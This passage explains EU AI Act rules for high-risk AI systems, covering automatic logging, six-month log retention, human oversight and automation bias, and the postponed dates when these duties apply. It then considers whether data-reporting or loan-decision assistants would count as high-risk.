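The European Union's AI Act requires some of this record-keeping for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the systems' suppliers and the organizations that use them to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

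Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively. They must be able to interpret its output correctly and to disregard or override it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved their start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk AI embedded in products, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation.

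An assistant that only reports inspection totals probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but one that helps a bank decide who gets a loan could. Even then, none of these articles sets a general requirement to link each answer to its source rows.
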